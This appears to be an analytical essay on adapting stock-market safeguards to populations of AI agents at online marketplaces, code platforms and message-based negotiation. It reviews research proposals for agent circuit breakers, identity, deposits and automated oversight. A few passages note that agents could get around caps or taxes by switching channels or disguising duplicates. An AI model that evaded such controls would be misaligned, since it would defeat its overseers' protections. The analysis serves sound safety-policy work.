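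A shared rule limits every agent equally, so it can remove the competitive disadvantage of showing restraint, but agents still need good dispositions. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends both, and proposes requiring every agent to meet safety standards before entering the market.

### How far the market evidence goes

In financial markets, the case is strongest for rules that block a particular extreme action. A price band can prevent a sale at a penny even if it doesn't bring buyers back. There is less evidence that halts calm a market, and China's circuit breaker may have increased the selling. Fees on messages had mixed results, and in Milan the quantity on offer fell.

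Even the successful rules were rarely right the first time. US exchanges took 24 years and several changes to reach the present thresholds for market-wide halts. Whoever writes the first rules for agents on a new kind of venue should expect to make similar mistakes. The market record supports limits on clearly harmful actions better than it supports attempts to calm a whole population of agents.

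### Six conditions behind the market rules

Every order on an exchange passes through the exchange's own computers, which can refuse it. The exchange also has a shared number to act on, the price. Without such a number, somebody has to judge whether the situation is abnormal, and that takes time.

A false alarm does limited damage in financial markets because a pause of a few minutes harms most investors little. If a rule acts too late, exchanges can reverse some of the damage by undoing trades, as they did after the Flash Crash. Both conditions make it less risky to let a rule act automatically.

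Exchanges know which member firm sent each order, so they can cut that firm off or charge it a fee. The SEC can make all US stock exchanges follow the same rule. In 2016, the pound kept falling elsewhere after one futures exchange had halted trading, which shows why such an authority matters.

The table applies these conditions to three typical uses of AI agents.

| Condition | Buying at an online marketplace | Proposing changes on a code platform | Negotiating by message |
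|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | Yes, for purchases there | Yes, for projects there | No |
| A common number | Prices and units sold | Number of requests, but not their value | None |
| A cheap pause | Usually | Usually, except for urgent security repairs | Only if there is no deadline |
| Actions can be undone | Mostly, until the goods ship | Changes often can, but reviewers' lost time can't | Some deals can, but disclosed secrets can't |
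| Known identities | The paying customer, but perhaps not the agent | Often only an account name | Often only what the other side claims |
| An authority over every venue | No | No | No |

The missing authority matters most when trouble can spread from one venue to another. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, illustrates this with a fictional disaster. A major internet provider fails, and its customers' agents rent servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the surge for an attack and shut out new customers. Some businesses switch to their own servers, which use so much electricity that the power companies' agents impose blackouts.

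Each safeguard in the story protects one company but shifts the problem to the next. A halt that applied to all the companies would need a single authority over both cloud computing and electricity, and no stock market regulator has ever had to cover industries that different.

A company's decision to pause its own AI training is even less like a market halt. A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone at a threshold set in advance, whereas the company's managers choose when to stop and resume, and its rivals can keep training.

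### Purchasing agents at a marketplace

Of the three uses, buying at a marketplace is the most like trading on an exchange. In an invented example, a portable heater costs $50 and a false report spreads that heaters will soon run out. A thousand households have purchasing agents, and each agent orders two heaters within a few minutes. The sellers' programs raise the price by $1 for every 50 heaters sold.

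| Rule | Setting | Heaters sold before the rule acts | Price by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 in all | $90 |
| Message cap | Ten orders a minute for each agent | 2,000 in all, as the cap never acts | $90 |
| Order band | No purchases at $60 or more, 20% above yesterday's price | 500 | $60 |
| Halt | A 15-minute stop after 100 sales in five minutes | 100 | $52 |

The message cap fails in the example because the agents are a thousand separate customers, each sending only one order and doing nothing unusual. The cap would do better against a single faulty agent that tried to send 1,000 orders in a minute, since only ten would get through.

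The band limits how much the households overpay, but it would not help in a shortage if the price stayed steady. If the sellers had only 600 heaters and kept charging $50, the first 300 agents would take them all and 700 households would get none. A limit of one heater per household would serve 600 households instead of 300. Shops already use such limits, which work better here than a price band. But the marketplace has to know who its customers are, or an owner with ten accounts could buy ten heaters.

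The halt would act in both cases because the number of sales triggers it. However, it can't do as much as a halt in a stock market, where new buyers may arrive within seconds, because the heater market is short of sellers, who may need weeks to get more stock. A 15-minute pause therefore helps only if somebody corrects the false report during it, or if the marketplace uses the time to share out the stock more fairly. If a real cold spell caused the rush, the halt would delay people who urgently needed a heater. The agents could also buy from other shops during the halt and move the shortage there.

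Price limits look more useful against the sellers' own programs. If Amazon had rejected any price more than double the starting price, it would have stopped the two booksellers on the third day. The limit would need exceptions for goods that had become scarce, but a person could review those cases without delaying ordinary sales.

### Agents that propose changes to code

Programmers use code platforms to share software that others can use and improve. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. AI agents can write these proposals much faster than people can check them.

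Suppose 300 agents find the same fault in a popular project and each opens one request to repair it. A maintainer who can check 20 requests a day would need 15 days to check them all. Each agent has done something useful for its owner, and a cap on each agent would again not help, because each opened only one request. The platform could instead allow only 20 open requests from agents per project. That would limit the queue to one day's work, but 20 copies of the same repair could fill it and shut out an urgent security fix.

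A charge for duplicates would address the cause more directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes one for databases that many agents share. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant with the existing content, and a low fee to add something new. On a code platform, the fee would be low for the first repair and high for copies of it. But an agent could rewrite a copy to make it look new. Tomašev and colleagues also note that some redundancy can be useful. For example, a second, independent repair might show that the first one was wrong.

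The platform could also adapt the order-to-trade ratio by comparing the requests an agent opens with those that maintainers accept. Under the EU formula, an agent with 50 requests and five acceptances would have a ratio of 50/5 − 1 = 9. Unlike a simple count of requests, this ratio takes some account of quality. However, it is undefined for a newcomer with no acceptances, and an owner could lower an agent's ratio by setting up a project that accepts all the agent's requests. The platform would have to exclude such projects, much as Oslo's exchange ignored tiny trades.

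Halts are less of a problem here than in the heater example, because most repairs can wait a day. But the maintainers would face the same pile of requests after a halt unless the platform also removed the duplicates.

### Agents that negotiate by message

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) predicts that personal assistants will bargain with one another at ever higher speed, a practice it calls high-frequency negotiation. According to early studies cited in the paper, more capable assistants already get better deals for their users. Users could therefore end up in a race like the one between trading firms.

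If either owner in a sale can spend $10 on extra computing to win $15 from the other, both have reason to spend it. If both do, they reach the same deal as before, and each is $10 worse off.

A limit of five offers per side, or one sealed offer an hour, might save both owners the money, much as a batch auction is meant to make speed less valuable. But either rule needs a gateway that can count the offers, and agents could avoid it by switching between email, a chat service and direct contact. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests very small taxes on interactions between agents, while warning of risks and downsides. Agents could avoid such a tax in the same way.

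A price band would not work either, because most deals between agents have no common market price to set the band around. Two agents may be negotiating a delivery date, a guarantee and a penalty for delay at once. A halt would also come too late if an agent had already revealed the most its owner would pay, because the other side would still know that figure when talks resumed.

Other remedies suit messages better. A cooling-off period would let either agent's owner cancel more deals after they were made. To protect secrets, Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it had enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget.

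### What researchers propose, and what remains untested

Some of the missing conditions could be created. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) proposes shared systems and protocols outside the agents that would connect actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Markets do these jobs by labeling orders, setting price bands and canceling bad trades. If agents had to communicate through a common protocol, it might also provide a gateway for messages, though only for agents that could not easily use another channel.

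*Distributional AGI Safety* has the most detailed plan for circuit breakers. The mildest would raise costs or limit messages for particular agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an abnormal share of resources. Each agent would also need a digital identity tied to a legally responsible owner. For important tasks, it might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently.

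The paper does not say how large a rise in transactions should trigger a pause. This is a serious gap, because a threshold that is too low can stop a healthy system. The US exchanges had set theirs too low by 1997, despite having decades of price data.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes dividing oversight between programs and people. Some programs would watch for trouble, and others could freeze an account or transaction while collecting evidence. Human experts would review only the hardest cases. Computer Weekly reports that Breeden likewise considers it unrealistic for a person to oversee every action an agent takes. Citigroup's staff failed to act on alerts, which is another reason to let programs freeze an account or transaction before people review it.

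Chiodo and Müller propose a register of important systems, licences for the people or companies behind them, and automatic shutoffs. They argue that covering only some systems could still achieve a lot, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Among 100 systems there are 4,950 possible pairs. If 50 of the systems have good safeguards, neither system has them in only 1,225 pairs, about a quarter of the total.

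This calculation assumes that a safeguard on one side is enough. It was enough for the booksellers, whose loop ended when one of them switched off its program. But in the Flash Crash, many firms' automatic shutoffs removed buyers and deepened the fall in individual shares. A shutoff can stop a loop between two programs, but it may worsen a cascade if the program it stops was helping to keep the system stable.

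The suggestion that a shutoff at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital also shows how hard it is to choose a trigger. Knight was such a large broker that it would have passed that level on any normal day. A limit on unwanted positions would have avoided this problem.

Hammond and colleagues emphasize research more. They want developers to test how different models behave together, since companies now mostly test them in isolation. They also want developers to draw lessons from the regulation of financial markets.

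These ideas are at an early stage. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. They recommend supervised pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Chiodo and Müller call their work an early concept paper. Wang and Saxena tested a freeze on AI agents, but only in a simulated stock market.

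An online marketplace could run a simpler trial without waiting for a regulator. It could apply purchase limits and short halts to randomly chosen products, then compare shortages, prices and cancelled orders with those for other products. Sudden rushes on single products are probably common enough to give results within months. The marketplace would also have to check whether the agents had moved to similar products without the limits, or to another shop.
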